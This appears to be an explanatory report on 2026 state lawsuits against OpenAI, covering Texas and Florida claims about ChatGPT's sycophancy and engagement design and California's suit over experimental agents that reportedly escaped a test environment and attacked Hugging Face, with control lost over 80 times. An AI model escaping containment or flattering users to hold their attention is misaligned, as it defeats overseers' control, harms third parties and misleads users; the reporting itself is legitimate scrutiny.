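Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in Collin County on 23 October. The two counts allege violations of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its SCOPE Act, a law on children's online safety. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports that Attorney General Ken Paxton wants $10,000 for each violation, independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for Texas minors. The ban goes well beyond the other states' demands. It would protect children from a flattering chatbot but also take away homework help and the protections OpenAI built into its teen version.

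Texas alleges that OpenAI broke the law in part because ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to earn the "trust and further engagement of its users", according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Florida's complaint uses the same words. Both states also accuse OpenAI of "a web of deceit", quote Altman's 2015 remark about AI ending the world, and contrast OpenAI's early valuation of $17 billion with its current one. Texas has updated the current figure from $850 billion to $1.4 trillion.

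Texas either copied from Florida or had some of the same help. Because of the overlap, Texas's suit is not independent evidence that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hold people's attention. Published accounts of the Texas petition don't mention sycophancy, but the petition overlaps so much with Florida's that it may well repeat Florida's argument about it. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* gives the main allegations as harmful advice and a chatbot that is "addictive to children".

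The suit also has an obvious political context. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) points out that Paxton filed it eleven days before an election in which he was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose own AI business competes with OpenAI. The allegations could still be true, but the timing and Musk's backing are reasons to judge them on the evidence in the petition rather than on the fact that another state has sued.

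### California's suit is about autonomous agents

California's case, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November, instead concerns the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by experimental OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped and misled the public about its precautions.

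The California Attorney General's office announced its suit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and described the subject as cybersecurity incidents. The introduction to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions neither sycophancy nor engagement. Headlines about "another state suing OpenAI" can therefore mislead. A victory for California wouldn't establish whether ChatGPT flatters people or whether flattery is unlawful.

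| Suit | Sycophancy | Engagement | Autonomous agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, June | Prominent in the facts, unnamed in the counts | Central to the alleged motive and named in the counts | None |
| Eight states, October | Supporting evidence | Supporting evidence | Yes, with a separate count in Iowa |
| Texas, October | Not mentioned in published accounts | One of the alleged unlawful practices | Not mentioned in published accounts |
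| California, November | Absent | Absent | The whole case |

Claims about agents entered the states' suits only after the July attack. On 3 August, Bird led 15 states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). Ten weeks later, her lawsuit combined claims about sycophancy and agents. Both rest on the theory that OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered, but they concern different conduct. Sycophancy concerns what ChatGPT tells a user, whereas the agents attacked another company's computers during an experiment that involved no ChatGPT users.

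California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, so the court orders California wants could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

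California's account of its investigation is also relevant to the June subpoena. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. His lawyers write that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. This is one side's description, and New York may be getting fuller responses. But California still learned of more than 80 incidents when OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. A similar gap between public and private information about sycophancy would be what the states are looking for in their joint investigation.

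### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not immediately comment on Florida's suit, according to Quartz (2026), or on Texas's. In response to the eight October suits, the company said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and acknowledged that "no system can be perfect". It offered to work with the states on policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company".

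OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a similar complaint about California's suit. He said the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office, a word the company also used when it received the June subpoena.

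The complaint about being singled out is partly fair when it comes to sycophancy, because researchers have found sycophancy in every major company's chatbots. It is less useful as a legal defence, because a state that accuses OpenAI of deception has to prove what OpenAI told its customers, and it doesn't matter much whether Google's chatbot flatters people too.

In its published replies, OpenAI doesn't address the allegation that it made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking. Its mention of break reminders comes closest. It could have cited the large drop in sycophancy scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Its lawyers may prefer to save that for court, or may worry that citing it would draw attention to GPT-4o's behavior.

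### Where the cases stand

In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court. Florida seems to have prepared for a dispute over jurisdiction. Its complaint disclaims any federal claim and describes the children's privacy rules as a standard for judging unfairness under Florida law. The states that sued in October also filed in their own courts, mainly under their own consumer-protection laws. The Florida ruling should help them if OpenAI tries to move their cases to federal court, although it doesn't bind federal judges in other states.

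Florida is also pursuing a criminal investigation. Prosecutors opened it after reviewing chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting, according to the attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The investigation concerns possible help with an attack, not flattery, though a state police official quoted in the announcement described ChatGPT as "a machine programmed to please". The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September 2026.

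A state judge could be the first to decide whether making a chatbot too agreeable can break consumer-protection law. Similar claims are before ten state courts, and the judges may well disagree. Because the states tend to present sycophancy as background, a court could also rule on OpenAI's claims about safety without deciding anything about sycophancy.

### How the suits relate to the joint investigation

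Florida filed its complaint before New York served the June subpoena, so it could not have used documents from the subpoena. The October suits came four months after the subpoena, so the states' lawyers could in principle have seen some of OpenAI's documents, but there is no public sign that they did. Bernard and Hendrix describe the suits as relying on OpenAI's own admissions, statements by whistleblowers and incidents that were already public.

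It is also unclear which of the suing states belong to the coalition, and a separate suit doesn't mean that a state has left it. Bird's explanation for suing separately was about state law, and Opsahl's report of the press conference doesn't mention the June investigation. Iowa and West Virginia were already interested in sycophantic outputs, since both signed the December 2025 letter on the subject. California was willing to investigate alone, since it issued a separate subpoena, but it could still belong to the coalition for other purposes.

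Meta's experience suggests that the state lawsuits and the subpoena investigation could eventually be settled together. Massachusetts fought its own case against Meta before it joined the August settlement. OpenAI, like Meta, would have reason to want one agreement that ended every state's claims.

Until then, the lawsuits give the states a second way to obtain documents. Once a case survives an early motion to dismiss, each side can normally demand records from the other and question witnesses under oath. Material from an investigation often stays confidential, but lawyers show their best evidence to a jury in open court. If OpenAI has internal records that connect flattery with return visits, the public might first see them at a trial in Florida or Iowa, even if New York's investigators obtained them earlier.
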